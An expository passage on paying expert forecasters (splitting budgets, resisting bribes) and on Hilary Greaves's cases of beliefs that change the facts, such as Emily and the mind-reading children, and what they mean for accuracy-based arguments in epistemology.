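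The city can do better by consulting more experts. If it divides the budget and the influence equally among $n$ experts and their combined stake stays the same, the overspending falls by a factor of $n$. Wüthrich and colleagues show that, for a family of decisions that includes this one, a scheme with payments steepest where the decision is most sensitive to the reports comes within a logarithmic factor of the best possible. But dividing the budget means each expert is paid less, so she has less reason to work on her forecast.

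Bribes are easier to stop than private interests because somebody has to pay for them. Suppose a builder earns 10% of whatever the city spends and offers the expert a share of the spending. If the true risk is 20%, the city would spend \$20 million even without the bribe, and the builder has to pay the expert her share of that too. With a single expert, the builder gains nothing from a bribe once the city's budget for payments reaches \$25 million, which is more than it would spend on the barrier. With 25 experts, \$1 million is enough.

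### Beliefs that change the facts

A forecaster who announces 100% while believing 80% is lying. But a forecast can also affect the outcome when the forecaster sincerely believes it, and in 2013 the philosopher Hilary Greaves asked what a person should believe when the belief itself affects the facts. Her question matters for the argument that the rules of probability and updating are justified because they make beliefs accurate. If accuracy is the aim, it is unclear why a person should not adopt a belief that changes the world in ways that make it easier to be accurate.

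In one of her cases, Alice hopes for a promotion from an insecure boss who prefers diffident employees. If her confidence in being promoted is $x$, her chance of promotion is $1-x$. Only a confidence of 50% matches the resulting chance, and it also has the best expected Brier score. The two criteria agree here by coincidence, because 50% is the only confidence at which her Brier score is the same whether or not she is promoted.

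In another case, Emily sees a child playing in front of her. Ten more children are in a summerhouse and can read her mind. Each of them will come out with probability $1 - x/2$, where $x$ is her confidence that there is a child in front of her. If she is certain the child is there, each of the ten has an even chance of coming out, so her best expected Brier score for the ten is −2.5. If she becomes certain that no child is there, she loses 1 for being wrong but knows that all ten will come out. Her total is then −1, so she is more accurate overall if she denies what she sees. Under the log score, complete denial would bring an infinite penalty, but she would still do best to lower her confidence to about 6%.

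Greaves found that most of her cases can be handled by a theory that counts only what a belief causes and ignores what it is merely a sign of. The theory fails in the case of Emily and the children, because Emily's belief does cause the children to come out. No other theory that Greaves considered gave the intuitively right answer in that case either.

One reply is that Leonard Savage's formulation of the standard theory of rational choice applies only when a person's choice doesn't affect the probabilities of the states she is uncertain about. Greaves's cases break this condition, so they would show only that the theory has been used where it doesn't apply. On this view, a belief should fit the world, and rearranging the world to fit a belief is a different activity. This explains why Emily shouldn't give up her belief in the child. But it also means that arguments from accuracy don't apply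 to many ordinary beliefs, such as an athlete's confidence before a race.

The proofs that conditionalisation maximises expected accuracy compare beliefs while holding the facts fixed. Ordinary decision theory would also count the effects of adopting each belief, and if those effects were included, the proofs would no longer support the usual rules. Other philosophers therefore conclude that anyone who relies on the proofs has to explain why expected accuracy should be calculated without those effects, and that the value of accuracy is not enough to explain it.

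Counting a belief's effects also causes trouble when the chance of the outcome matches whatever confidence the agent has. In a third case from Greaves, Bob is about to leap over a chasm, and his chance of success equals his confidence that he will succeed. His expected Brier score is −0.25 if he is 50% confident, and 0 if he is certain of success or certain of failure. An agent that aims at accuracy and counts these effects would therefore become certain of one or the other, with no evidence for either and no preference for surviving.
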